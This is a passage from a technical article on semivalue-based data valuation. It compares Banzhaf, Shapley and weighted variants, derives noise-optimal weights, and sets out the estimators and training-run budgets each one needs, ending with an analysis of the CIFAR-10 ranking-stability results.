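The formula is easier to understand from the noise in a comparison of two players. The following expression is a derivation from the model, not a result that Li and Yu state. Under a weighted Banzhaf value, the noise in $\phi(i) - \phi(j)$ has variance

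$$2(\sigma_{11}\sigma_{22} - \sigma_{12}^2)\; m(w)^{n-2}, \qquad m(w) = (1-w)^2\sigma_{11} + 2w(1-w)\sigma_{12} + w^2\sigma_{22}$$

Each of the $n-2$ players outside the comparison contributes one factor $m(w)$. That factor is the variance of a mixture of the player's two numbers, with a share $w$ of the "present" one. Choosing $w$ is like dividing money between two investments to get the smallest overall risk, and $w^*$ is the division that achieves it. Here are some examples for ten players:

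| $\sigma_{11}$ (absent) | $\sigma_{22}$ (present) | $\sigma_{12}$ | $w^*$ | Banzhaf noise relative to noise at $w^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 3.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.86 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 3.2 |

When the two variances are equal, $w^*$ is one half regardless of the covariance, and the Banzhaf value is optimal. When they differ, $w^*$ gives more weight to the less noisy coalitions. In the third row, the standard deviation of the noise in the Banzhaf value is 3.2 times that of the best choice and exactly equal to that of leave-one-out.

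Li and Yu tested the formula by adding artificial Kronecker noise to deterministic scores for ten training points, with variances of 1.5 and 0.5 in either order. The formula predicted the most stable weights well. They also fitted the model to real training noise on two small data sets, iris and phoneme, again with ten training points. The formula gave $w^*$ = 0.5255 and 0.5341, and these weights produced the most consistent rankings of all the weights compared. Both are so close to one half, the Banzhaf weight, that the choice hardly matters. If $\sigma_{12}$ is not negative, the model implies that the Banzhaf value has less than 2 percent more noise in each comparison than the values with these weights.

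The model is much less plausible for large data sets. With 1,000 players, a 1 percent difference between $\sigma_{11}$ and $\sigma_{22}$ makes the noise variance of the full set about 21,000 times larger or smaller than that of the empty coalition. Li and Yu acknowledge that the model is idealised, and they could check fitted noise only in simple cases. In their larger benchmarks, the most consistent $w$ was above one half for some data sets and below it for others.

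The criterion also accounts only for the noise. Moving weight to less noisy coalitions will not make a ranking more stable if the players contribute almost equally to them.

### A signal that fades as coalitions grow

We have good reason to expect differences between players to shrink in larger coalitions. *Accelerated Shapley Value Approximation for Data Evaluation* (Watson, Kujawa and colleagues, 2023) uses a known result about the stability of learning algorithms. For some simple models, including regularised logistic regression, adding one point to $k$ others changes the test loss by at most a constant divided by $k$.

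Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, find the same pattern when the players are whole data sources. In a large coalition of $k$ sources, the marginal contribution of source $i$ is approximately

$$\frac{n_i\, c_i}{k\,\bar n}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of data points in the source, $\bar n$ is the average number per source, and $c_i$ measures how far the source's mix of data differs from the usual mix in a way that affects utility. The gap between two sources then shrinks in proportion to $1/k$ as well. The theory assumes that utility depends only on the mix of the pooled data. Doubling the data by copying every point would change nothing, which is reasonable, but so would doubling it with fresh data of the same mix, which often helps a real model.

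Kwon and Zou asked how reliably a marginal contribution can be measured at each coalition size. They hold one data point fixed, draw the other $n-1$ points at random from a population, and average the fixed point's marginal contributions over all coalitions of $j-1$ others. For coalitions much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$, and under a further technical condition, the variance of this average is approximately

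$$\frac{j^2 \zeta_1}{n}$$

where $\zeta_1$ measures how much the expected marginal contribution depends on any one of the other points. The average itself usually gets smaller as $j$ grows. Kwon and Zou therefore expect the *signal-to-noise ratio*, the size of the average effect divided by its standard deviation, to fall.

The theorem does not quite prove this, because $\zeta_1$ also changes with $j$ and could shrink fast enough to cancel the $j^2$. The simulations are more convincing. With 500 artificial data points, the ratio generally fell as coalitions grew, for both regression and classification. Kwon and Zou then took 200 points from each of four data sets and mislabelled a random tenth of them. In small coalitions, the correct and mislabelled points had clearly different marginal contributions. In coalitions of more than 150 points, the two groups' confidence bands overlapped in every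 data set.

With 200 players, the Shapley value puts a quarter of its weight on coalitions of 150 or more other players, where Kwon and Zou could no longer tell good labels from bad. They therefore argue for Beta Shapley weights such as Beta(16, 1), which favor smaller coalitions. The inclusion probability under Beta(16, 1) varies but averages 1/17, so the average coalition contains about 12 other players.

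Beta(16, 1) was also the best of the methods Kwon and Zou compared at finding mislabelled points. They scored each method by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards catching mislabelled points without flagging correct ones. Averaged over 15 data sets, Beta(16, 1) scored 0.458, the Shapley value 0.411 and leave-one-out 0.178. A method that used only coalitions with one other point scored slightly lower than Beta(16, 1), at 0.442, because models often failed to train on so little data. The Shapley value did slightly better than the rest when they removed the lowest-valued points from the full set, a task in which large coalitions matter more. They did not test the Banzhaf value.

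### Two kinds of noise

The noise in Kwon and Zou's analysis comes from variation in the rest of the data set, not from the training seed. The same point would have had a different value if the other points had been different. Wang and Jia point out that the Beta Shapley experiments used only deterministic training. Repeating such a valuation exactly on the same data therefore gives the same values.

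Training more times on each coalition averages out seed noise, but it doesn't reduce the variation that comes from which other data is in the pool. A developer with ten reinforcement learning environments could measure seed noise by repeating the valuation with new seeds, and the other variation by replacing some of the environments and repeating it. Weights that reduce one kind of variation may not reduce the other.

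Wang, Kang and colleagues, in *On the Reproducibility of Data Valuation under Learning Stochasticity*, examined seed noise directly. They compared the effect of adding one training point with the variation between training runs. The signal-to-noise ratio was highest on very small data sets, peaking at 15 images or fewer for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They designed a data value, TinyMV, around this pattern and report that its rankings are more reproducible than those of existing methods. So in this case seed noise also favours small coalitions, far smaller than those the Banzhaf value uses.

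Other measurements differ on where the signal is strongest. On MNIST, Wang and Jia found roughly the same ratio at every coalition size. Watson and colleagues trained a small image classifier 1,000 times on the same ten images and measured the effect of adding one more. The effect averaged −0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.14 and a standard error of 0.004, so even 1,000 runs did not show whether the extra image helped or harmed. The classifier had learned nothing useful from the ten images, and its loss was always worse than that of random guessing.

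Watson and colleagues therefore leave out both the smallest and the largest coalitions. Their *δ-Shapley* value averages marginal contributions over coalitions of intermediate size, for example from one third to two thirds of the data. Its rankings correlated with ordinary Shapley rankings at 0.84 to 0.98 and took up to 9.9 times less computing time to produce. These experiments do not test whether the rankings stay stable when the seed changes, because Watson and colleagues kept the order of the training data fixed within each comparison.

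Small coalitions can help only if the model can learn from them. A classifier that starts from random weights may learn nothing from ten images, while one pretrained on similar data may learn a lot. Watson and colleagues got a correlation of 0.84 for a pretrained classifier using coalitions of about 20 images. Reinforcement learning on environments also starts from a trained model, so a coalition of one or two environments may be informative.

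### Matching the weights to the signal

A simple rule would give the best weights if the size of the gap at each coalition size were known. The rule below is derived from the formulas for semivalues and independent noise, and is not a theorem from any of these papers.

The rule uses two quantities from the safety-margin proof: the average gain $\Delta^{(k)}_{ij}$ from having $i$ instead of $j$ in a coalition of $k$ members, written $d_k$ here for short, and the pairwise weight $q_{k-1}$ at that size, which Wang and Jia write, up to scale, as $w(k) + w(k+1)$. With one training run per coalition and independent errors of standard deviation σ, the gap between the two values and the noise in it are

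$$\text{gap} = \sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\binom{n-2}{k-1} q_{k-1}\, d_k, \qquad \text{noise} = \sigma\sqrt{2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\binom{n-2}{k-1} q_{k-1}^2}$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\frac{\text{gap}}{\text{noise}} \le \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\binom{n-2}{k-1} d_k^2}$$

and the two sides are equal only when $q_{k-1}$ is proportional to $d_k$. The best pairwise weight at each size is therefore proportional to the true difference at that size. If the difference is the same at every size, the best weights are equal, and the Banzhaf value is optimal.

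The rule extends to noise that depends on coalition size. If the errors are uncorrelated and have variance $\sigma_k^2$ at size $k$, the best weights are

$$q_{k-1} \propto \frac{d_k}{\sigma_k^2}$$

Li and Yu's formula is a special case. When the difference is flat and $\sigma_{12} = 0$, the variance in their model changes by a factor of $\sigma_{22}/\sigma_{11}$ with each added player. The matching weights are then those of the weighted Banzhaf value with $w = \sigma_{11}/(\sigma_{11}+\sigma_{22})$, which is $w^*$.

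The Banzhaf value can do badly when two players differ mainly in small coalitions. In an example with ten players and equal noise, player $i$ is worth $2\sigma$ more than player $j$ when each is alone, and this gap shrinks to a third with each extra member, to $0.67\sigma$, then $0.22\sigma$. The best weights also shrink to a third at each step, and they give the weighted Banzhaf value with $w = 0.25$. Its gap between the two players is $0.465\sigma$, with noise of $0.216\sigma$. The Banzhaf value has much less noise, $0.088\sigma$, but its gap is only $0.078\sigma$ because it gives most of its weight to coalitions where the players hardly differ.

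The table shows how often each semivalue puts the pair in the wrong order if the noise is normally distributed. The last column gives the lowest error rate that any weights can achieve.

| Gap between the players at size $k$ | Banzhaf | Shapley | $w = 0.25$ | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: $0.1\sigma$ | 13% | 34% | 32% | 13% |
| Slow decline: $0.5\sigma / k$ | 10% | 26% | 17% | 9% |
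| Fast decline: $2\sigma / 3^{k-1}$ | 19% | 8% | 2% | 2% |

In the last row, the Banzhaf value is wrong more than twice as often as the Shapley value. In the middle row, where the gap declines as Tamine and colleagues' theory predicts, the Banzhaf value is almost as good as the best weights. With ten players, most coalitions have between three and seven members, and $1/k$ does not change much over that range. A declining signal therefore rules out the Banzhaf value only if the decline is steep.

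Equal weights are also suboptimal when the signal-to-noise ratio is constant, as on MNIST. If the gaps between players, $d_k$, shrink in proportion to the noise, $\sigma_k$, as coalitions grow, the best weight is proportional to $1/\sigma_k$. This gives large coalitions more weight, because with equal weights the noisier scores from small coalitions would dominate the total error.

These calculations assume one run per coalition. In the fast-decline example, a developer who can choose which coalitions to run could instead use all 1,024 runs on single players, about 102 runs each. The gap would then be about 14 times its noise, compared with 2.2 times for the best weights with one run per coalition. But the resulting ranking would describe only how useful each player is alone.

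### When the order itself depends on the weights

The matching rule assumes that one player is better at every coalition size. If the order reverses at some sizes, which player should rank higher depends on the weights, even without noise.

This happens with sources A and C in the picture example, where A is 22 points better alone but 8 points worse beside B. A ranks higher than C if the comparison of the two alone gets more than about 27 percent of the pairwise weight, and lower if it gets less. Each order is correct for a different use of the data, since A is the better choice for someone who will use only one source and C is better for someone who already has B.

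Stability alone can't determine which weights to use. Ranking the sources alphabetically would be perfectly stable but useless for valuing them. In Li and Yu's benchmarks, the weights that gave the most consistent rankings were usually not the best at finding mislabelled data.

The rule also leads to different weights for different pairs. Two near-copies of the same data may differ slightly at every coalition size, while two unrelated sources may differ a lot in small coalitions and very little in large ones. A semivalue must use the same weights for every pair, so the best weights for a whole ranking are a compromise.

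### Choosing weights in advance

To use the matching rule, a practitioner needs to know how the gaps between players and the noise change with coalition size. If runs share seeds, correlations between the errors also matter. The overall scale of the gaps does not matter, since multiplying them all by ten leaves the best weights the same.

A pilot experiment can measure the noise with fairly little compute. Suppose a developer picks three coalition sizes, chooses five coalitions of each size, and trains four times on each coalition, for 60 runs in all. If the noise is roughly normal and similar among coalitions of the same size, these runs give the standard deviation of the noise at each size to within about 18 percent.

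The gaps are much harder to measure. If two players differ by a tenth of σ at some size, estimating that difference with a standard error of half its true size takes about 800 pairs of runs, which is enough for a full valuation of ten players.

Estimating a typical gap for all players together is more practical. The scores of different coalitions of size $k$ vary partly because of noise and partly because their members differ. Subtracting the noise variance from the total, as Vary and colleagues do in their work on data attribution, leaves the variance due to membership. If players' contributions are roughly additive among coalitions of that size, dividing this remaining variance by $k(n-k)$ gives a number proportional to the square of the typical gap. Repeating this at several sizes shows roughly how fast the signal declines, although the estimates will be poor when noise makes up most of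 the variance.

Comparing several sets of weights does not necessarily require more training. *One Sample Fits All* (2024) describes a way to estimate every average whose weights depend on coalition size from the same set of runs. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* also applies other semivalue weights without further training. A developer can therefore split the runs into two halves with different seeds, compute rankings from each half under several sets of weights, and see which set produces the most similar rankings. This comparison is safer when limited to weights that suit the intended use, because agreement between the halves does not show that a ranking is useful.

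No general method yet exists for finding the best weights before a valuation starts. Kwon and Zou left open which weights are optimal and suggested that the answer may depend on the task and the data. Li and Yu called for a way to identify the most stable value in advance. Tamine and colleagues' 2026 theory predicts how quickly the signal declines for large collections of data sources but does not model seed noise.

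Without a pilot, the intended use is the best guide. The Banzhaf value suits someone who expects to keep about half of the players, while someone who will drop only a few needs a larger $w$. If the use is also unknown, the Banzhaf value is a sensible default, since it has the largest safety margin and loses little when the signal declines slowly. The main risk is that the model learns most of what it can from one or two players, because the gaps may then almost vanish in the middle-sized coalitions that carry most of the weight in the Banzhaf value.

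## Estimating the values from a limited number of training runs

An exact valuation of ten players takes 1,024 training runs, and one of twenty players takes more than a million. In practice, people train on a sample of coalitions and estimate the values from the resulting scores. These estimates are inaccurate because each score contains seed noise and because the sample may happen to favour some players. An *estimator* is a rule for calculating such an estimate. One semivalue can have several estimators, and some need far more runs than others.

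### Maximum sample reuse

The obvious way to estimate a Banzhaf value is *simple Monte Carlo*. For player A, this means tossing a fair coin for each of the other players to decide whether they join the coalition, training on that coalition with and without A, and averaging the difference in score over many such pairs of runs. But each pair helps to value only A, so ten players need ten separate sets of runs.

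Wang and Jia proposed *maximum sample reuse* (MSR), which uses every run for every player:

1. Toss a fair coin for every player and train a model on the players that come up heads.
2. Repeat with new tosses and a new seed until the budget of $m$ runs is spent.
3. For each player, take the average score of the runs that included it and subtract the average score of the runs that did not.

If $m_i$ of the runs included player $i$, the estimate is

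$$\hat\phi(i) = \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{S \ni i}\hat U(S) - \frac{1}{m-m_i}\sum_{S \not\ni i}\hat U(S)$$

The coin for A does not affect the other coins, so runs with A and runs without A contain the same mix of other players on average. The difference between the two averages therefore comes from A.

Suppose that six runs on the three picture sources, free of seed noise, gave these scores:

| Coalition | A | A, B | C | B, C | A, B, C | none |
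|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 56 | 58 | 34 | 66 | 72 | 10 |

The runs with A average 62 and the runs without it average 36.7, so A's estimate is 25.3. The same calculation gives 32 for B and 16 for C. The true Banzhaf values of A, B and C are 23, 20 and 16. B's estimate is 12 too high because, by chance, A and C were each in two of the three runs with B but only one of the three runs without it, so B's estimate includes part of their contribution.

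### Permutation sampling

*Permutation sampling*, the standard estimator for the Shapley value, draws a few random orders of the players, trains a model after each player joins, and averages what each player added.

With the order C, A, B, the score goes from 10 to 34, then to 68, then to 72, so C adds 24 points, A adds 34 and B adds 4. With the order B, A, C, the score goes from 10 to 52, then to 58, then to 72, so B adds 42, A adds 6 and C adds 14. Averaged over the two orders, the estimates are 20 for A, 23 for B and 19 for C. The true Shapley values are 24, 21 and 17.

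Each order requires $n$ runs, since the score of the empty coalition needs measuring only once, and yields one marginal contribution per player. Each score is used in the estimates of at most two players, the one that has just joined and the one that joins next, whereas MSR uses each score in the estimates of all $n$ players.

### How the cost grows with the number of players

Wang and Jia proved bounds on the number of runs for scores between 0 and 1. Suppose we want every estimated value to be within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Up to a constant factor, it is enough to use

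$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{n}{\delta} \ \text{ runs for simple Monte Carlo}, \qquad \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{n}{\delta} \ \text{ runs for MSR}$$

MSR needs fewer runs by a factor of $n$. The factor is the same if the target is the Euclidean length of the error vector, although both estimators then need $n$ times as many runs. Wang and Jia also showed that any estimator of the Banzhaf value needs at least about $1/\varepsilon$ runs to reach the first target.

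These bounds show how the number of runs needed grows, but they are a poor guide to how many runs to plan for. In the proof for MSR, the chance that any value is off by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $5n\,e^{-m\varepsilon^2/32}$. With ten players, this bound requires about 88,000 runs to keep every error below five percentage points with 95 percent confidence. A normal approximation requires about 3,200, even if the scores are as spread out as the range from 0 to 1 allows. Going from ten players to a thousand raises the number of runs the bound requires by only two thirds.

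A further theorem covers noisy scores. The number of runs stays the same, but the guarantee gains an error term that more runs do not reduce. With noise of σ in each score, this term is 2σ, which exceeds the players' effects when those are smaller than σ. Like the safety margin, it is a worst-case bound. If every run has a fresh seed, the errors average out as runs are added.

### What a hundred runs buy

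For a given budget, variances are more informative than these bounds. The variances below come from counting the runs in each average, not from theorems in the papers.

Let $s^2$ be the variance in utility between coalitions chosen by fair coin tosses. Under MSR, about $m/2$ runs include a given player and $m/2$ do not. Each score varies around its group's average with variance of roughly $\sigma^2 + s^2$, so the difference between the two averages has variance

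$$\frac{4(\sigma^2 + s^2)}{m}$$

With $m$ training runs and $n$ players, permutation sampling completes $m/n$ orders. Each order gives one contribution per player, which is the difference between two noisy scores. If a single score has variance $\sigma^2$ across seeds, this noise adds a variance of $2n\sigma^2/m$ to each player's estimated value. If leave-one-out divides the runs equally among the full set and the $n$ sets with one player missing, the added variance is $2(n+1)\sigma^2/m$. Simple Monte Carlo has $m/(2n)$ pairs of runs for each player, so the added variance is $4n\sigma^2/m$.

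With ten players and 100 runs, the standard deviations from seed noise alone are:

| Estimator | Noise in one value | Noise in the difference between two values |
|---|---|---|
| MSR (Banzhaf) | 0.20σ | 0.28σ |
| Permutation sampling (Shapley) | 0.45σ | 0.66σ |
| Leave-one-out, equal repeats | 0.47σ | 0.47σ |
| Simple Monte Carlo (Banzhaf) | 0.63σ | 0.89σ |

The last column matters more for a ranking. If one player is worth half of σ more than another at every coalition size, and seed noise is the only error, MSR puts the pair in the wrong order about 4 percent of the time, leave-one-out 14 percent and permutation sampling 23 percent. Leave-one-out does better than permutation sampling because both players' values use the same full-set score, which cancels when they are compared.

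Simple Monte Carlo and MSR both estimate the Banzhaf value, but the noise in their estimates differs by a factor of more than three. The stability of a published ranking can therefore depend as much on the estimator as on the semivalue.

### When coalitions differ more than seeds

The table leaves out $s^2$, which can cancel MSR's advantage. Permutation sampling compares coalitions that differ by one player, so most of the variation between coalitions drops out. MSR compares groups of unrelated coalitions, so it must average that variation out.

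Suppose that ten players each add the same amount $v$ to any coalition. Then $s^2 = 10v^2/4$, and seed noise is the only source of error in permutation sampling. MSR loses its advantage once $s$ exceeds 2σ, which means $v$ exceeds about 1.26σ. When $v$ is 2σ, the error in one value is about 0.66σ for MSR and 0.45σ for permutation sampling. When $v$ is 0.2σ, MSR's error is 0.21σ, barely more than in the table. MSR therefore works best when seed noise is larger than the effect of any one player.

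*Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) compared estimators without seed noise. The players were the input features of a trained model, such as a loan applicant's income, and the utility was the model's prediction when it received only some of the features. With $20n$ evaluations, simple Monte Carlo had a lower median error than MSR on all eight data sets. On a credit data set with 20 features, the relative squared error was 0.016 for simple Monte Carlo and 0.051 for MSR. When Liu and colleagues added random noise to the utilities, simple Monte Carlo became the worst estimator.

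Wang and Jia had found the opposite in their own noiseless test on ten artificial data points, where MSR converged much faster than simple Monte Carlo. This is probably because adding one point to a tiny training set can help a lot or do harm, depending on the other points. Simple Monte Carlo then averages over widely varying contributions and loses its main advantage.

The version of MSR that Witter and colleagues write as a weighted sum is best avoided, because its variance depends on the size of the scores as well as their spread. For the Banzhaf value, it adds twice the score of each run the player took part in, subtracts twice the score of each run the player did not, and divides by the total number of runs. The estimate is correct on average, but in the picture example, where the scores average 52 with a variance of 374, it has roughly eight times the variance of the difference between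 averages. Subtracting the average score from every run's score first removes nearly all of the problem.

### Correcting for the other players

The error in B's estimate came from an imbalance in who else took part. Because the records show who took part in each run, the least-squares fit can correct for this imbalance. This is the same fit that gives the Banzhaf values when it covers every coalition. For the six runs above, it gives 26 for A, 17 for B and 19 for C. Its squared errors add up to 27, compared with 149 for MSR. It still puts C ahead of B, so six runs are too few for a reliable ranking even without seed noise.

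Liu and colleagues give a short proof of the link between this regression and the Banzhaf value. They code each player as $+\tfrac12$ in the coalitions it belongs to and $-\tfrac12$ in the others. Any two players are on the same side in half of all coalitions and on opposite sides in the other half, so their columns of codes are orthogonal. Each player's coefficient is therefore the same as in a regression on that player alone. It equals the average score with the player minus the average score without it, which is the player's Banzhaf value.

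A random sample of coalitions is only roughly balanced, and the regression adjusts for the imbalance. This removes the additive part of $s^2$, which is a quarter of the sum of the squared Banzhaf values. In the picture example, the additive part is 296 out of 374. The other 78 comes from interactions, mainly the overlap between A and B.

Liu and colleagues' estimator, also called Kernel Banzhaf, removes much of the rest by training on each sampled coalition and on its complement, the set of all the players left out. Two players who are together in a coalition are also together outside its complement, so an interaction between them changes both scores equally and cancels when the regression compares the scores. In the example, 75.5 of the 78 comes from pairs of players and cancels this way.

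The correction needs more runs than players, and estimating all the contributions together slightly reduces precision. With ten players and 100 runs, the seed noise in one value rises from 0.20σ to about 0.21σ. If each player is worth 2σ and the contributions are additive, the total error is also about 0.21σ, compared with 0.66σ for plain MSR.

On the credit data set, regression reduced the median error to 0.0009. Its advantage over MSR shrank as Liu and colleagues added noise, and at high noise the two performed alike. This agrees with the formula, because regression reduces $s^2$ but cannot reduce $\sigma^2$. On a small training budget, regression on complementary pairs is still the better default, since it has almost no downside when $s^2$ is small and helps a lot when $s^2$ is large.

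### Main effects and datamodels

Statisticians call this set-up a *two-level factorial experiment*. An agricultural researcher might test fertiliser, irrigation and a new seed variety by trying combinations of them on different plots. The *main effect* of fertiliser is the average yield of the plots with it minus the average yield of those without. If every combination appears equally often, this difference is fertiliser's Banzhaf value. Leave-one-out corresponds to changing one factor at a time. The factorial design gives more precise estimates for the same number of plots because each plot provides information about every factor.

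The coalitions can also be chosen systematically instead of at random. Textbook designs choose combinations so that any two factors are both included or both left out in exactly half the runs, which makes the plain averages and the regression agree. A design with 12 runs can handle up to 11 factors this way. In small designs, however, interactions between some factors can be mistaken for main effects of others.

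Training data attribution uses the same regression. A *datamodel*, which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, predicts a model's output on one test example from a list of the training points used. To fit it, a researcher trains many models on random subsets of the data and regresses their outputs on which points were included. Wang and Jia note that the coefficients are Banzhaf values if each point has a 50% chance of inclusion and the regression doesn't penalize large coefficients.

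*One Sample Fits All* extends the link to other semivalues. The regression must give each coalition of $k$ members the weight $p_{k-1} + p_k$, the same sum that appears in the proof about the safety margin. Each player's fitted contribution then differs from its semivalue by the same constant, so both produce the same ranking.

Penalties can change this. For weighted Banzhaf values, the paper combines its result with one by Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues (2022) to show that a penalty on squared coefficients multiplies every value by the same factor, which preserves their order. A penalty on absolute coefficients moves every value towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. Using this second penalty to reduce noise therefore loses the order of the players with the smallest effects, including slightly harmful ones.

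### Reusing runs for other semivalues

Wang and Jia claimed that an efficient MSR estimator is unique to the Banzhaf value. The approach goes wrong for the Shapley value, which averages over an inclusion probability $t$ drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. If we drew a new $t$ for each run, included every player with that probability, and compared the averages as before, the runs that include A would tend to have a higher $t$. With ten players, the runs with A would contain six of the other nine on average, and the runs without A would contain three. The comparison would therefore credit A with the contribution of three other players, even if A contributed nothing.

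One remedy is to sample coalitions by flipping a fair coin for each player and then reweight the scores, but some of the weights are very large. With ten players, the empty coalition comes up about once in 1,024 runs, and its score would have to be multiplied by 51. Wang and Jia point out that such large weights make the calculation unstable when there are many players.

They also proved that another way of drawing coalitions would let plain averages work only if the semivalue's weights formed a geometric series, in which each weight is a fixed multiple of the one before. They wrote that the Banzhaf value was the only known data valuation method with this property. Weighted Banzhaf values have it too, since their weights, $w^s(1-w)^{n-1-s}$, change by the same factor with each extra member.

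Li and Yu used this to extend MSR. Their estimator differs from MSR only in including each player with probability $w$ instead of $1/2$. The number of runs it needs grows with $n$ at the same rate as for the Banzhaf value. In a test with 16 training points and $w = 0.8$, it was far more efficient than two estimators based on marginal contributions.

A biased coin makes the two groups unequal in size. About $wm$ of the $m$ runs include a given player and $(1-w)m$ leave it out, so the random seeds add a variance of $\sigma^2/(m\,w(1-w))$ to the player's estimated value. With 100 runs, the standard deviation of this noise is $0.25\sigma$ at $w = 0.8$ and $0.46\sigma$ at $w = 0.95$, where only about five runs leave the player out.

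### How far newer estimators close the gap

The Shapley value can also reuse runs, but the procedure is more elaborate. *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues, 2023) estimates each player's average score with and without it from separate runs. In half of the runs, a coalition of size $k$ is drawn with probability proportional to $1/k$, and its score updates the "with" average of every member. Small coalitions are drawn more often but have fewer members, so each player is equally likely to appear in a coalition of any size, as the Shapley value requires. The other half of the runs favour large coalitions in the same way and update the "without" average of every player left out.

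Kolpaczki and colleagues prove that the variance of this estimator, called SVARM, is at most of order $\log n/(m-n)$, compared with $n/m$ for permutation sampling. With ten players and 100 runs, 20 of them for warm-up, the seed noise is about 0.37σ in one value and 0.38σ in the difference between two values.

The estimator in *One Sample Fits All* also sorts the runs by coalition size. For each player and each size, it keeps one average for the runs that included the player and another for those that did not. At the end, it combines these averages using the weights of whichever semivalue the user wants. It trains once on every coalition of 0, 1, $n-1$ or $n$ members, and draws the size $k$ of each remaining coalition with probability proportional to $1/\sqrt{k(n-k)}$. For the Shapley value, the number of runs needed for a given total error grows in proportion to $n\log n$, the same rate as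 when MSR estimates the Banzhaf value.

With ten players and 100 runs, the seed noise for the Shapley value is about 0.27σ in one value and 0.34σ in a difference, if each group has its expected number of runs. These noise levels are about 70 percent of the way from permutation sampling's to MSR's for single values, and more than 80 percent for differences. With many players and a large enough budget, the noise in one value approaches $\pi\sigma/\sqrt m$, compared with $2\sigma/\sqrt m$ for MSR, so MSR's advantage levels off at a factor of about 1.6. Its advantage over permutation sampling keeps growing with $n$.

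These noise figures come from calculations rather than experiments. The experiments in *One Sample Fits All* fixed the random seed inside each utility function, so they measured only the error from sampling coalitions.

Witter and colleagues combine sample reuse with regression, and their method works for any semivalue. They fit a model to the scores, calculate the fitted model's semivalues exactly, and then apply MSR to the residuals. The remaining error depends on how well the model fits rather than on all of $s^2$. To avoid bias, they divide the runs into ten parts and correct each part with a model fitted to the other nine.

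With $40n$ evaluations and a model built from decision trees, the average squared error for the Shapley value was 11 times lower than with permutation sampling. For a range of semivalues, the error was 390 times lower than with the best earlier estimator. As in Liu and colleagues' work, the players were input features and each evaluation took little compute. Such large gains are unlikely when every score comes from a noisy training run, because no fitted model can predict the seed noise. The tree models also did worse than an older linear method when evaluations were scarce, so a linear fit is safer with a hundred runs.

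### New coalitions or repeated ones

Since utility is defined as an expected score, it may seem natural to train several times on each coalition before moving to the next. For a fixed budget, this is usually a mistake. With $k$ runs on each of $m/k$ coalitions, the variance of the MSR estimate is

$$\frac{4(\sigma^2 + k s^2)}{m}$$

Repeats leave the seed part unchanged, because the same number of runs enters each average either way. They multiply the other part by $k$, because the estimate uses fewer coalitions. If $s = \sigma$, training once on each of 100 coalitions gives an error of 0.28σ, while training five times on each of 20 coalitions gives 0.49σ. If $s^2$ is close to zero, or regression removes nearly all of it, repeats do little harm but still don't help.

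It is therefore usually better to use a run on a new coalition than to repeat an old one. An exception is when there are few players. Five players have only 32 coalitions, so 100 runs are enough to cover each one three times. Once every coalition has the same number of runs, the sampling error is zero and only repeats can reduce the noise.

Repeats can also make sense if a new coalition is expensive to prepare. Suppose that preparation costs $c$ and each run costs $r$. The best number of runs per coalition is then about

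$$k = \frac{\sigma}{s}\sqrt{\frac{c}{r}}$$

or one if the formula gives less. When preparation costs as much as a run and $s$ is half of σ, the answer is two.

Finally, measuring σ requires a few repeated training runs. Without them, a poor fit could mean either noisy training or strong interactions between players. Training a second time on ten of the coalitions gives an estimate of σ to within about 22 percent, and the extra scores can also go into the regression.

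## What the stability experiments found

The best-known evidence for the Banzhaf value is an experiment that Wang and Jia ran on CIFAR-10. They mislabeled a random tenth of 2,000 photographs and valued each photograph by its effect on the accuracy of a small neural network. To estimate the Shapley and Banzhaf values, they drew 50,000 coalitions for each and trained five networks on every coalition, each with a different seed. Leave-one-out got the same number of training runs. The five resulting sets of values for each semivalue differed only because of the seeds.

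The Spearman correlation between two runs is 1 if they rank the photographs identically and about 0 if their rankings are unrelated. It averaged 0.856 for Banzhaf, 0.038 for Shapley and 0.001 for leave-one-out. Under Shapley and leave-one-out, fewer than 10 percent of the photographs in the top half of the ranking stayed there in all five runs. Unrelated rankings would give about 6 percent.

Each number comes from a whole valuation procedure, which includes a semivalue, an estimator and a sample of coalitions. The gap between 0.856 and 0.038 could come from any of these three parts.

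### Shared coalitions and unequal estimators

The five Banzhaf runs used the same 50,000 coalitions. If a photograph happened to be in coalitions whose other photographs were unusually helpful, all five runs gave it a value that was too high by the same amount, and this error counted as agreement. The rankings would be less consistent if each run used new coalitions.

We can estimate how much less from the earlier variance formula for MSR. If we treat the Spearman correlation as an ordinary one, an agreement of 0.856 means that whatever the five runs had in common varied about 5.9 times as much as the seed noise. This common part includes both real differences between photographs and sampling error from using the same coalitions. If seeds caused 3.43 times as much variance as the choice of coalitions, as they did for Vary and colleagues' image classifier, using new coalitions for each run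 would lower the agreement only to about 0.81. Sharing coalitions would explain all of the agreement only if the choice of coalitions caused about six times as much variance as the seed.

The estimators matter far more. Wang and Jia estimated Banzhaf values with MSR, which used all 50,000 runs for each photograph's value. They estimated Shapley values with permutation sampling, where 50,000 runs cover only 25 random orders of 2,000 photographs, so each value was an average of about 25 marginal contributions.

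The table below applies the formulas for seed noise to this experiment. It assumes that the true values have the same standard deviation under both semivalues, 0.021σ, which is roughly what the Banzhaf result implies. SVARM is the method by Kolpaczki and colleagues that reuses runs to estimate the Shapley value.

| Semivalue and estimator | Seed noise in one value | Agreement if seed noise were the only error |
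|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf, MSR | 0.009σ | 0.85 |
| Banzhaf, simple Monte Carlo | 0.40σ | below 0.01 |
| Shapley, permutation sampling | 0.28σ | below 0.01 |
| Shapley, SVARM | 0.03σ | 0.4 |

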